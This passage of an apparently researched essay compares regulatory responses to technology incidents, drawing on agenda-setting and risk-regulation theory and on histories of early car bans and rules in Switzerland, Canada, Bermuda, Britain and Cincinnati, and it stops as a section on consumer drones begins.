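# Which technology failures produced precise rules and which produced sweeping bans

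## What counts as a precise rule or a sweeping ban, and how an incident leads to either

When a new consumer technology causes its first accidents, thefts or scares, some governments write rules against the particular thing that went wrong, and others ban the technology. Cars drew both responses within a few years. The Swiss canton of Graubünden closed its roads to cars in 1900, while Britain required licences for drivers and number plates for cars in 1903. Governments have since split in a similar way over drones, rental e-scooters, battery-powered vehicles, crypto exchanges and driverless cars. They now face the same choice over AI agents, which were involved in many incidents in 2026. These agents are AI systems that take actions in software or on the internet over many steps, with little or no human approval of each one.

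The trigger incident is the event, or series of events, that lawmakers or officials give as their reason for acting. Officials choose which events to cite, so it need not be the first or worst accident.

### Telling a rule from a ban

A precise rule is a legal requirement aimed at a named cause of harm, such as a part, a speed, a place or an operator's conduct. It leaves the technology lawful for everyone who complies. A sweeping ban prohibits a whole technology, or its main use, and reaches careful and careless users alike. Plenty of real measures fall somewhere in between, and three questions help to place them:

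1. How much of the technology does the measure forbid?
2. Can a careful user still use the technology lawfully?
3. When does the measure end?

A speed limit, for example, forbids only driving above a set speed. A careful driver can obey it without giving up much, so it hardly matters that the limit has no end date. A law against private cars on all public roads forbids nearly everything that people buy cars for, and drivers can't comply just by being careful. An end date matters a great deal for such a ban, because without one it lasts until there are enough votes to repeal it.

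The question about the careful user often decides how to classify rules that look similar. A rule against flying drones near airports leaves a drone owner most of the country to fly in. A rule against flying within a kilometre of any building also restricts only where people can fly, but it leaves a city dweller nowhere to fly legally.

Precision here means how narrowly a measure is targeted, and has little to do with how clearly it is worded. "No motor vehicle may use the roads of this canton" is a sweeping ban, even though a driver, a policeman and a judge will all read it the same way. A duty to ride "with due care near pedestrians" has a narrow target, but riders may not learn what it requires until a court decides a case. Officials sometimes defend a ban by saying that everyone can understand it and the police can enforce it. That may well be true, but it leaves open whether the measure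 had to cover so much.

Governments often use several instruments that fall between a speed limit and a total prohibition. A product standard is a published technical specification, with tests, that a product must meet before anyone may sell or use it. A licensing regime allows an activity only with a permit, which carries conditions and which the authority can withdraw. A single-company suspension stops one company's product or service but leaves its competitors free to operate. A moratorium is a temporary ban, usually meant to give officials time to study the problem or write rules.

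| Measure | What it forbids | Can a careful user carry on? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product standard | Products that fail the tests | Yes, with a product that passes | Usually no date |
| Licensing regime | The activity without a permit | Yes, if the authority grants permits | The permit may lapse; the regime stays |
| Single-company suspension | One company's product or service | Yes, through a competitor | When the authority lifts the order |
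| Moratorium | The technology, or new uses of it, for a time | Not until it runs out | On a date or after a stated event |
| Sweeping ban | The technology or its main use | No | On repeal, unless the law sets a date |

These answers describe the measures as written, but any of them can work more like a ban in practice. An authority that never grants a permit has banned the activity without a new law. A product standard that no existing product can meet stops sales until manufacturers can comply, if they ever do. Suspending the only company in a market leaves customers without a supplier, and a legislature can renew a moratorium every year for a decade. The number of permits granted, the share of products that pass and the date lawful use resumed are therefore often better evidence for classifying a measure than its text.

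An incident reporting duty requires companies or users to tell a public authority about defined kinds of failure within a set time. It is at the mild end of the range because it doesn't ban any product or activity. It can still affect later rules, since officials who know the cause of an accident can write a rule against that cause.

### From an accident to the government's agenda

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 as part of a theory of how new laws come about, summarised in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). In his account, three streams run side by side in any government: problems competing for attention, policies that their advocates already hold ready as solutions, and politics, which covers who is in power, what interest groups want and what mood the public seems to be in. A window for new law opens when advocates join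 a problem to a ready solution at a moment when the politics allow it. A focusing event such as a crash or a fire may push a problem to the top, which statistics alone seldom do.

This affects the form of the law as well as its timing. If the solutions mostly exist before the accident, the measure that follows depends partly on whether what was already available was a draft standard, a licensing scheme borrowed from an older technology, or an old campaign for a ban.

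Kingdon's definition of a focusing event was loose enough to include powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. Under Thomas Birkland's narrower definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and the harm falls on a definable area or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, so officials and companies have little chance to prepare their version of the story. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. They could also mobilize interest groups, some of which tried to widen the issue and others to contain it.

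The term includes the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much influence an event will have. Many disasters bring only a burst of news coverage. DeLeo and colleagues point to research on floods in which single events usually did not open a policy window; experience had to accumulate, sometimes including that of neighbouring jurisdictions. They cite the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. They also cite school shootings, which take up much of the American political agenda but seldom change policy, in part because rival groups fill the debate with their own versions of the problem.

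Policy can go unchanged for long periods partly because of what Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called policy monopolies in 1993. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes these as stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and who gets access to the institutions that decide it. Policy can change when such a monopoly breaks down. A new consumer technology may have no policy monopoly, so the first agency or campaign to define the problem could have unusual influence, though this is an inference from the theory rather than a finding.

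The choice between rules and bans depends most on how people define the problem. DeLeo and colleagues list framing among the conditions that give an event its power, and note that it narrows the range of possible solutions. If people blame a battery fire on a badly made charger, the obvious remedy is a standard for chargers, but if they blame the presence of lithium batteries in homes, that standard will seem inadequate. An event also gives advocates of particular policies the rhetorical means to make their case more effectively, so Birkland (2018) has called the idea that the event itself settles which account is right appealing but in need of careful consideration. Traceability, meaning how easily an incident can be tied to an identifiable operator and a specific cause, also matters a great deal. Where it is poor, competing accounts can persist for a long time.

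### Alarm that feeds on its own repetition

Advocates need an audience, and the best-known account of how public alarm grows is *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999). It builds on a psychological finding called the availability heuristic, which is that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. In an availability cascade, somebody expresses a fear, others repeat it, and each repetition makes the danger easier to recall and therefore more plausible.

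Two motives drive the repetition. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk reasonably rely on what others appear to believe. In a reputational cascade, people go along or keep quiet to avoid disapproval, whatever they privately think. The two usually reinforce each other. Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs", and acknowledge that such campaigns often do good by forcing attention to a neglected problem.

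Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that stood beside more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. Heavy rain made the old canal overflow in 1976. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that the toxicity was not threatening. A resident, Lois Gibbs, began organising her neighbours in 1978 after reading frightening reports in the local paper. That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to leave. The other residents wanted to know why they should stay. Within weeks the state's governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families.

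Scientists who doubted the danger spoke up almost at once, but they risked being accused of helping a cover-up. In 1980 a study reporting chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents leaked to the press before peer review. It reached the front page of the *New York Times* in May, and President Carter ordered another 700 families relocated that month. Reviewers later discredited the study. Congress passed the Superfund law for cleaning up waste sites before the end of 1980, with $1.6 billion for the first five years, and had allocated $13.6 billion by 1994. Follow-up studies by the state health department found no abnormal health trends among the residents. Kuran and Sunstein judged that the evidence available in 1999 did not prove the site had ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

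By their account, the EPA had been drafting an ambitious law on contaminated sites before the publicity of 1978, so panic alone does not explain the law. The alarm got the bill passed and may have made the programme larger, but officials had already designed much of it. This fits Kingdon's idea that policy solutions are often developed before the problem they are eventually used to address gets attention.

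Kuran and Sunstein want to shield civil servants from surges of this kind, with peer review of the science and cost-benefit analysis of proposed rules. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object to this way of treating public fear, which Sunstein carried into later work. They argue that risk regulation also endorses one contested cultural vision over another, and that leaving the decision to expert cost-benefit analysis hides that role. They concede that hiding it may be the best defence of Sunstein's programme, since it keeps the law out of divisive politics. Better statistics could change a town's mind about banning a noisy new vehicle if it had misjudged the accident figures, but not if it had judged them correctly and decided that it did not want its streets to be like that.

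### Overreaction by mistake and by choice

Policy scholars call a policy an overreaction when its burdens are out of proportion to its benefits. By this definition, a sweeping ban isn't necessarily an overreaction. A total ban on a very dangerous product of little use may be proportionate, and a narrow rule can be an overreaction if it makes a million owners replace a part that hardly ever fails.

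In *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, Maor (2019) says that most of the field has treated over- and underreaction as errors, or as responses that political executives never intended. He argues that leaders sometimes choose a disproportionate response deliberately. To calm a frightened public quickly, a government might accept a measure that it expects to cost more than it saves. It might also overreact only in speeches and leave the law unchanged. If Maor is right, better information will not always lead to a narrower measure, and the size of a ban is not enough to conclude that the officials who imposed it panicked. That conclusion requires evidence of what they knew and what alternatives they had.

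### What a scandal does to public demand

Much of this theory assumes that voters change their minds after an event. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler tested that assumption with an experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States (*In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, 2026). In March 2023 they surveyed people on their views of technology regulation. Ten days later they invited the same people back and randomly assigned each to read one of two articles. One described the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy obtained private data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The other was a neutral piece about a familiar retailer's ordinary business. A total of 3,986 people completed both rounds.

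Readers of the scandal article wanted more regulation than readers of the neutral one in all four countries. On a five-point scale the gap ran from 0.10 points in Britain to 0.32 in the United States. Left and right did not differ significantly in how they reacted. The article had a larger effect on how much people cared: the personal importance they gave to the issue rose by 0.44 points on average. Among centrists and conservatives who read about the scandal, the share strongly in favour of regulation went from 36% before to 50% after, and among progressives from 53% to 63%. (Those percentages compare the same readers at two dates, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison with the neutral group.)

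Anger seems to have driven the change in people's attitudes. The scandal article raised anger by 1.58 points, and in a statistical analysis anger accounted for nearly all of the change. The researchers could not assign anger at random, so this part of the result depends on more assumptions. They also checked whether the article had merely stirred up people who were already furious with technology firms, but those people's attitudes changed less than calmer people's did. The researchers acknowledge a weakness, which is that the article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, and this may have angered readers separately from the data breach.

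This study doesn't show whether angry voters want bans. The survey asked whether government should increase its regulation of technology companies, whether it should stop them profiting from private information or spreading false content, and whether more regulation would be worth fewer inventions. Someone who wanted one precise rule on data sharing could have given the same answers as someone who wanted Facebook closed. The study also measured people's opinions and stated intentions shortly after they read a single article, not how legislatures vote.

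### When a worse disaster yields less policy

If anger and attention were all that mattered, the worst events would bring the most law. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, built a mathematical model of climate disasters in which this can fail. A government that wants to be re-elected decides, just after a disaster, how much effort to put into preventing future ones (mitigation) and how much into rebuilding. The economy produces

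Y = A × K × (1 − δD)

where K is the stock of capital, A is its productivity, D is 1 if a disaster has struck and 0 if not, and δ is the share of output that a disaster destroys. Voters do not know the true level of hazard. After a disaster their estimate of it jumps by more than a rational forecast would, and this is how the model represents a focusing event.

The disaster then has two opposing effects on policy. Voters expect more disasters, so they value prevention more. But the government has less output to spend and more to rebuild, so each unit of prevention requires more money, staff and political attention. Prevention falls when the second effect is larger than the first. A larger δ strengthens both effects, but not equally at the extreme. Once voters already think another disaster is very likely, a further small reduction in the probability may be worth less to them, while the cost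 of rebuilding keeps growing. The most severe events can therefore produce less preventive policy than moderate ones.

As an illustration, the three economists used the eight major storms that struck western Europe in 1990. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had the most abnormal year by their own historical standards. None of the 16 countries compared had passed a climate mitigation law in the 1980s. Over the following decade, those four passed fewer than the other twelve, and the gap was statistically significant at the lenient 10% level from the third year on. The economists point out that the comparison includes too few countries to test the model.

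The shortage of money applies poorly to consumer technology, since a scooter crash does not shrink a national economy. The shortage of staff and attention may apply better. A small agency with many accident reports has to decide whether it has the staff and time to write a standard, test products and inspect sellers. It may do nothing, or it may prefer a ban because a ban is quicker to draft. The model can't predict which, because its government decides only how much preventive effort to make, not what form that effort takes.

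### The range of responses after a crisis

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) examines how governments respond to crises, using ten historical case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. Some governments made cosmetic changes that masked inaction, while others strengthened incentives, demanded more transparency, reorganised the responsible agencies or tightened standards. Narrow technical remedies date back at least to the nineteenth century, when railway accidents led to mandatory safety equipment (Balleisen, *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, 2014).

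The book's *Introduction* (2017) describes a common sequence. People first come to agree that an event was a crisis. Agencies, legislative committees, scholars and often an official commission then investigate its causes, ask whether better policy could have prevented it, and argue over what to change. Sometimes the investigation starts before people agree there was a crisis. The book's main practical proposal is that governments set up standing expert bodies to investigate crises, so that somebody competent is ready to find the cause before the argument over remedies is finished.

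*Recalibrating risk* (2017), the editors' closing chapter, rejects the idea that crises always produce regulation. It suggests that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have led to little change, and that the American acid rain programme of 1990 was a large reform with no preceding crisis. The editors picked cases in which some regulatory change typically did follow a crisis, because they wanted to study how it came about. The book therefore cannot show how often a crisis leads to a rule, a ban or nothing.

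*Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014), a talk from the same research project, lists three possible reasons why responses differ: the political and social setting before the crisis, the type of crisis, and the choices of the people involved. These categories are sensible but very broad. The research as a whole explains better when governments act than how narrowly they act. The industries in *Policy Shock* are also a limited guide to consumer products. Oil, nuclear power and banking consist largely of big firms that regulators already knew, while a new gadget can reach many buyers before any agency is clearly responsible for it. Comparing places that responded differently to the same gadget at least holds the technology roughly constant, which makes the setting and the choices easier to see.

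## Early automobiles: road bans in Switzerland and Canada, licences and number plates in Britain

In 1900 few people had driven a car, and most car owners were rich. Governments had to decide what to do about a machine that frightened horses, covered villages in dust and went faster than other traffic. Switzerland makes a useful comparison because its cantons, the member states of the federation, mostly set their own traffic rules until the 1930s. According to the Swiss National Museum's *Liquid manure to stop the ‘speeders’*, some cantons banned driving on Sundays, some banned it altogether, and others only set a speed limit of 30 km/h. Graubünden, a large mountain canton in the east, kept its ban the longest.

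### Twenty-five years without cars in Graubünden

Gaudenz Issler, a member of the cantonal parliament, bought the first car in Graubünden in 1897 but soon returned it because the roads around Davos didn't suit it. In August 1900 the canton's government, acting on its own authority, banned cars from all the canton's roads after many complaints about their speed, noise and smell, according to Landwehr's *Graubünden*, an article for the Swiss National Museum. Landwehr dates the ban to 24 August, while Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses* gives 17 August.

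The government later told parliament that car owners from outside had caused "real danger and serious nuisance" on the roads of the Engadine, the long valley that contains St. Moritz, and that this had led to the ban. Rosenfluh's *Als die Autos skifahren lernten* (2018) reproduces the passage. Beat Gugger, who curated a centenary exhibition in the valley, told the Engadiner Post (2025) that early cars drove over the gravel at up to 30 km/h and that there were some accidents in which teams of oxen or horses bolted. The ban therefore followed a series of scares and complaints rather than a single famous crash.

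At first the government granted exemptions. In 1906 the parliament drafted a law to open some roads to cars, but opponents forced a referendum, and on 13 October 1907 voters confirmed the total ban by a clear margin. The government kept approving exceptions until a law of 5 March 1911 took that power away. A press notice in the archive of the classic-car magazine Zwischengas gives the law's wording. The first article forbade cars, lorries and motorcycles on every road in the canton, and the second barred the government from issuing permits of any kind. Officials read this so strictly that a motorist could not even drive across a road that the canton had built or helped to pay for. The law also had no end date, so it was close to the extreme on all three tests for a sweeping ban.

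Motorists who reached the cantonal border had to hire animals to pull their cars. Karl August Lingner, who had made a fortune from Odol mouthwash, owned Tarasp Castle in the Lower Engadine. Horses pulled his limousine from the border to the castle, and he could start the engine only on his own land.

Accounts differ on how often Graubünden voted on cars. The most useful count is ten, which Swiss Spectator's *Graubünden Car Free 1900-1925* takes from Felici Maissen's 1968 history. In that count, the car's opponents won all five votes up to 1918, and five more votes followed by June 1925. Landwehr counts nine cantonal votes and a federal one, the Engadiner Post counts eight, and Zwischengas' *Das Jahrhundert des Automobils* counts only the seven popular initiatives. Swissinfo also counts ten but says voters refused any relaxation nine times in a row, which can't be quite right because they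 approved a trial opening of some roads in June 1923.

### Why voters kept the ban

Graubünden's roads were expensive, and local people paid for them. *Die Strassengeschichte des Kantons Graubünden vom 19. Jahrhundert bis in die Gegenwart* (Schiedt and Stirnimann, 2015) reports that at the end of the 1870s the canton had 7 kilometres of main and connecting road per 1,000 inhabitants, against a Swiss average of 2.5, and spent nearly twice the average per head on building roads. Municipalities did most of the maintenance, and in many places villagers did the work unpaid. The roads were made of crushed stone, gravel and sand, for carriages. In *Graubünden’s hairpin turn from car-free to four-wheel drive* (Steiner, 2025), the historian Simon Bundi says people seriously doubted whether so few taxpayers could keep them fit for cars.

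The people who drove on them were mostly wealthy visitors, and opponents emphasized this. In one leaflet they asked who would pay the farmer for the damage done by dust on both sides of the road, whether the road was there for "us or for foreign automobilists", and how the people whom motorists had killed would be brought back to life.

Safety was a real concern on mountain roads, where a bolting horse could take a carriage over the edge. But several influential groups also stood to lose money if cars were allowed. Hauliers feared for their livelihoods. The canton had been the majority shareholder of the Rhaetian Railway since 1896, as kulturforschung.ch's *Verkehrsverbindungen* notes, and the railway regarded motor vehicles as competitors for its goods traffic. Many resorts also favoured the ban because they promised quiet to guests from Hamburg, Berlin and London. One guest, the physicist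 Wilhelm Röntgen, liked to cross the Alps by private carriage and in 1905 was asking whether the horses were still afraid of cars.

Nobody recorded how much each reason counted with the voters. A speed limit would have reduced some of the danger to horses and walkers, but even slow cars raised clouds of dust on gravel, and a limit would not have changed who paid for the road. People could object to the dust and the expense without overestimating the number of accidents, so the ban fits the argument of Kahan and his colleagues about cultural values better than an availability cascade. It would also be odd for a cascade to last through so many votes over nearly two decades.

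### What changed their minds

The First World War did much to weaken the canton's ban on cars. The army took horses, food ran short, and lorries had to supply the population. Doctors demanded motor vehicles to reach patients in remote valleys. In October 1918 the Swiss federal government authorised the canton to issue permits for medical vehicles, despite the 1911 law, and from March 1921 doctors, fire brigades and certain other professions could use cars.

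The post bus probably mattered more to ordinary people. On 15 June 1919 the federal post office started a motor service between Reichenau and Flims that cut the journey by two hours and 50 minutes. The canton could not stop it because the cantonal ban did not bind the federal post office. For many residents the bus was their first contact with a motor vehicle, and they didn't have to be rich to ride in it. The service weakened the argument that motor vehicles were toys for outsiders in a way that campaigning by motorists could not have.

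Resorts changed sides too, as they came to fear that guests with cars would go elsewhere. The wish to attract visitors was also strong in neighbouring Uri. It had banned cars from its alpine roads in 1901, opened the Gotthard pass to them for a few hours a day in 1906, and removed that restriction in 1917. In 1922 it permitted a motor race over the Klausen Pass, although races were in principle illegal there and the organisers had to call theirs a "mountain test drive". The Uri government said openly that the event would promote tourism and bring money into the region. Between 12,000 and 15,000 people came to watch.

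Voters in Graubünden agreed on 24 June 1923 to open some roads to cars on trial. The trial law expired at the end of 1924 and the full ban of 1911 came back into force, so for nearly six months private cars were illegal again on roads where people had grown used to them. On 21 June 1925, 52% of those voting chose to admit cars. Many farmers were in the high pastures with their cattle at that time of year, and some people later said officials had picked the date for this reason. Steiner thinks the suspicion has some basis. The farmers' absence could have decided so close a vote, but that doesn't prove officials intended it.

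The police now enforced limits of 12 km/h in towns and villages and 40 km/h outside them. The canton continued to bar coaches for more than eight people until 1927, and it kept vans and lorries out of valleys that had a railway. These rules were precise, but the last one protected the canton's investment in its trains more than anybody's safety. There were only 136 registered passenger cars at the end of 1925, and the number of vehicles grew tenfold within six years. Dust, one of the original complaints, took longer to address. Asphalt was a technical remedy, but the canton did not have the money for it in 1900. From 1934 the federal government paid much of the cost of improving alpine roads, and the Julier became the first alpine pass with an asphalt surface.

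### Two islands that banned cars in 1908

Prince Edward Island, a farming province on Canada's Atlantic coast, had seven privately owned cars when its legislature voted unanimously to ban them. The ban became law on 26 March 1908. The economy was depressed and cars were a luxury. Residents complained that the noise terrified their horses, that farmers couldn't get their goods to market and that people were afraid to drive their carriages to church. Newspapers elsewhere in North America were incredulous. Stewart (1978), in *The Island Meets the Auto*, asked whether the law was as ludicrous as some historians had implied or was a "natural, even logical response" to conditions on the island. There is a good case for the second reading, because the ban deprived seven owners of the use of their cars, while thousands of people depended on horses that were not used to engines. Keeping the ban for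 so long after those conditions had changed seems less reasonable.

The province tried a compromise before it gave up the ban. In April 1913, after businessmen complained that the island was losing an estimated $90,000 in tourist revenue, the legislature allowed cars on Mondays, Wednesdays and Thursdays. It kept them off the roads on the two market days, on Saturday when people shopped, and on Sunday when they went to church. This precise rule addressed the complaints that had led to the ban. Farmers still objected, partly because the politicians had consulted businessmen and not them. In June each school district voted on whether to restore the full ban. Contemporary reports put support for the full ban at about 90%, but the government suppressed the official results.

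Prince Edward Island then let individual districts open their roads, later requiring a petition from 75% of residents. A motorist might drive through one community and have to hire a team of horses to cross the next. Frank Tuplin, a wealthy fox breeder from Summerside, where cars were still illegal, took his by train to Charlottetown, drove it around for the day and brought it home by rail. The island grew richer, mass production made cars cheaper, and horses and people saw more of them. In 1917 a bill to end the ban everywhere tied 14 to 14, and the Speaker broke the tie in its favour. The ban formally ended in 1919, although some farmers kept blocking roads for a few years.

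Bermuda, a British colony in the Atlantic, banned private motor vehicles in 1908 for the sake of its visitors. By 1905 it had a motor omnibus called the "Scarlet Runner". Livery stable owners, who hired out horses and carriages and had an obvious interest in getting rid of the omnibus, claimed that it frightened horses and made the roads unsafe. Rich Americans who came to the island to escape traffic supported them. *No Motors, Thank You!*, a page on the history of the island's railway, describes how the writer Mark Twain persuaded Woodrow Wilson, later President of the United States, to circulate a petition for a ban in early 1908, which attracted 111 signatures. A few months later the House of Assembly narrowly passed the Motor Car Act. Private cars stayed illegal until 1946, according to the page's main account, though it also gives 1948.

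Tourism helped to end the ban in Graubünden, where guests wanted to drive, and to create the one in Bermuda, where they wanted to get away from motorists. Bermuda still needed transport for its residents and a growing number of visitors. Its politicians argued over motor transport year after year, commissioned a study in 1922 and eventually built a railway.

### Britain's law for steam engines and its later rules for cars

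Britain's Parliament passed the red flag law in 1865, 21 years before Carl Benz patented his automobile. The law therefore cannot have been a reaction to the first car accidents, although a popular story says Victorian Britain responded to them by making a man with a red flag walk in front of every car.

Britain's early laws on road locomotives were written for traction engines, steam engines that could haul wagons or drive farm machinery. By the 1860s contractors were taking big steam ploughing engines from farm to farm. They could legally use horses to pull an engine along the road, but this made little sense when the engine could move itself. Manufacturers and progressive farmers therefore wanted a right to use the roads and an agreed set of tolls. The Locomotive Act of 1861 gave them both, with limits on size, weight and speed. People then worried that heavy engines would break up the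 roads, block narrow lanes and terrify horses, and the Act of 1865 tightened the rules. It still allowed engines of up to 14 tons and nine feet across. Some writers have blamed the stricter law on lobbying by the railways and the horse trade, but that explanation is disputed.

| Act | Vehicles covered | Top speed | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | Steam engines on public roads | 10 mph, or 5 mph in towns | Crew of at least two; limits on size and weight |
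| 1865 | The same | 4 mph, or 2 mph in towns | Crew of three, with one walking 60 yards ahead carrying a red flag |
| 1878 | The same | As in 1865 | Walker at least 20 yards ahead; no flag |
| 1896 | New class of vehicles under 3 tons | 14 mph, or a lower limit set by the authorities | No walker and no crew of three |
| 1903 | Motor cars | 20 mph, or a lower local limit | Registration, number plate and driving licence |

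The 1865 Act set a precise but burdensome rule for traction engines. The person required to walk ahead warned riders, helped to lead horses past and told the driver when to stop. The same conditions also applied to light cars and removed most of the reason to own one. Britain therefore had something close to a ban on cars for a while, although no one in Parliament had decided to ban them.

Motorists set out to test the law. In October 1895 the police stopped the inventor John Henry Knight's small petrol car in Farnham, Surrey. The magistrates fined Knight and his driver half a crown each, plus costs, for using a locomotive without a licence. About ten years later, Knight wrote that the offence was driving "without a licence and without a red flag", although Parliament had dropped the flag requirement in 1878. Some counties had kept it in their own byelaws, and retellings like Knight's may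 have helped spread the legend that national law still required the flag.

The change in 1896 came from lobbying rather than an accident. Sir David Salomons, the mayor of Tunbridge Wells, had organised a car exhibition the year before and spent many hours advising officials on what the law should be. Company promoters who hoped to build cars in Britain also pressed for reform. A Liberal government was about to introduce a bill when it fell in 1895, and its Conservative successor passed one. The Act distinguished vehicles under three tons from heavy engines and exempted the lighter vehicles from the old conditions.

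Parliament still wanted a speed limit, and in the Commons debate of July 1896 one member explained why it had to be a number. The existing offence was "furious driving", and a policeman judged it largely by how hard the horse was working. A fast horse could trot at ten or twelve miles an hour without attracting attention, while a driver who whipped a slow horse up to ten would seem to be driving furiously. A car ran as smoothly at one speed as at another, so a policeman could not judge it this way. The member thought 14 mph a reasonable maximum.

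The Motor Car Act of 1903 raised the speed limit to 20 mph. From 1 January 1904 it also required every owner to register the car with the county or borough council, which issued it a unique number. Driving on a public road without displaying that number became an offence. This made bad drivers much easier to trace, because a witness could give the police the number after the car had driven away. An Act of 1898 already required heavy road engines to carry plates showing their licence or registration, so Parliament had a ready solution of the kind Kingdon describes.

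Drivers also had to hold a licence, which cost five shillings and required no test, so it served more to identify drivers than to keep bad ones off the road. Almost every clause of the Act dealt with a particular part, place or kind of conduct. It created an offence of reckless driving and introduced requirements for brakes. Councils could ask for lower speed limits in particular places after a local inquiry, and they had to put up signs at dangerous corners, crossroads and steep hills.

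Motorists disagreed over the speed limit. John Douglas-Scott-Montagu, the member of Parliament who led the Automobile Club's work on the bill, supported a limit, and the club's chairman called him a traitor for it. The Act was due to expire at the end of 1906, and a Royal Commission examined the matter before then. A majority of its members recommended abolishing the limit, and they were also troubled by how the police enforced it. In a 1907 House of Lords debate, one peer complained that officers hid in hedges beside open roads, where fines were easy to collect, and left the villages unwatched. A precise rule against a real danger could therefore do little good if the police enforced it in the wrong places. Parliament still kept renewing the Act, and 20 mph remained the national limit until the Road Traffic Act of 1930.

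### Cincinnati's vote on speed governors

American cities had far more cars by the 1920s, and far more deaths. The historian Peter Norton, interviewed in 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, puts the toll at 17,000 to 18,000 people a year by 1923, three-quarters of them pedestrians. Low speed limits already existed, and in 1906 the median state limit for cities was ten miles per hour. But *Street Rivals* (Norton 2007) describes such limits as almost impossible to enforce, which led some residents to ask for governors, devices that stop an engine from driving a vehicle above a set speed. In a survey by the magazine *American City*, reported in 1926, about two-thirds of the police chiefs who answered wanted cities to require governors.

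In Cincinnati, Ohio, some 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance that would require every car in the city to have a governor that cut the engine out at 25 mph. This was a precise rule by the definition used for the other cases, since it concerned one part and one speed, but it threatened the car's chief advantage over a horse. The limit was well above the 8 mph for the business district and 15 mph for residential streets that the city had adopted in 1917. However, the governor would also have limited the car's speed in the countryside, where the owner might have bought it to go faster, and the ordinance would have applied to visitors' cars too.

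The city's car trade was alarmed and organised against the ordinance. According to Cincinnati Magazine, opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, including large corporations. Supporters raised $1,392.66, all of it from one manufacturer, Walter Pentlarge, who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. The opponents bought full-page advertisements warning that the ordinance would build "a wall around the city" and make Cincinnati a national joke. Estate agents predicted that property values would plummet, insurance executives predicted higher premiums, and a congressman said the courts would find the measure unreasonable. The one good technical objection was that a driver could put the car in neutral and coast downhill as fast as it would go.

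The ordinance lost in November 1923 by 92,427 votes to 14,012. It won only a third as many votes as it had signatures, so either many people changed their minds or signing had meant less than the organisers hoped. The opposition's money probably contributed to the defeat but doesn't fully explain it, because the opponents also included the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council, which were not part of the car business. The city recorded 103 deaths from motor vehicles that year, 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934. Because traffic was also growing, those figures don't show how many lives governors would have saved.

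Norton sees the Cincinnati vote as a turning point in a longer dispute over what streets were for. Before it, the law and public opinion mostly favoured pedestrians. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* quotes a New York traffic judge who explained in 1923 that driving was a privilege the state could restrict or withdraw entirely. Juries tended to make the motorist pay, no matter who was at fault. Norton argues that car clubs, dealers, manufacturers and taxi companies, who called themselves "motordom", learned from Cincinnati, more than from any other experience, that defeating bills one at a time would not be enough. They needed the public to accept that streets were for cars and that pedestrians had to look after themselves.

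In 1920 Charles Hayes, the president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned his colleagues that bad publicity over deaths could bring "almost unbearable restrictions". He wanted safety campaigns to focus less on speeding drivers and more on "jay walkers". A jay was a country bumpkin, so the word implied that anyone who crossed in the middle of the block didn't know how to behave in a city. Ridicule had an advantage over the law, because police who tried to keep people out of the road met fierce resistance, including from women in Kansas City who hit them with parasols.

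Safety campaigners had already tried shaming pedestrians in public. In Syracuse in 1913, a man dressed as Santa Claus shouted at careless pedestrians through a megaphone. In San Francisco in 1920, organisers pulled people into mock outdoor courts and lectured them in front of a crowd, and in Grand Rapids the next year, Boy Scouts handed out cards telling offenders that they were jaywalking. At a New York safety parade, a slow Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker. Los Angeles adopted an ordinance in 1925 that gave vehicles precedence over pedestrians, and a national conference on street safety based a model ordinance on it in 1927–28, as Norton explains in ITS International's *Walk don't walk actually just don't walk*. By 1930 most Americans accepted, some grudgingly, that streets were chiefly for motor traffic.

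Other historians put less weight on the industry's campaign. Scott Bottles concluded that the public in Los Angeles chose the car over mass transit, and John Rae considered Americans' "love affair" with the car important. Clay McShane emphasised an alliance between car interests and city planners who wanted to rebuild city centres around the car. Peter Baldwin found that new traffic rules and safety measures in Hartford, Connecticut, pressed pedestrians to give up the streets.

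Cincinnati offers some support for these other accounts. The 1917 rules that set its low speed limits also confined pedestrians to pavements and crossings, and police were arresting people for breaking them that summer. One of the first was a schoolteacher, Ella Bright, who had crossed the wrong way after getting off a streetcar. This was six years before the vote on governors, and the city was presenting the restrictions on walkers as their side of a bargain with motorists. Norton's evidence that the trade worked hard to shift the blame is convincing, but the blame might have shifted without those efforts in a city where voters rejected governors by nearly seven to one.

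## Consumer drones: registration in the United States, prohibition in India

Small drones with cameras became a mass-market product in the early 2010s. Most have four rotors and a battery, cost a few hundred dollars, and can be flown by a beginner within minutes of opening the box. Aviation regulators were used to trained pilots and known airfields, and now had to deal with a great many unidentified owners. Number plates work for cars, but nobody can read one on a drone 200 feet up, and the person flying it may be half a mile away behind a building.

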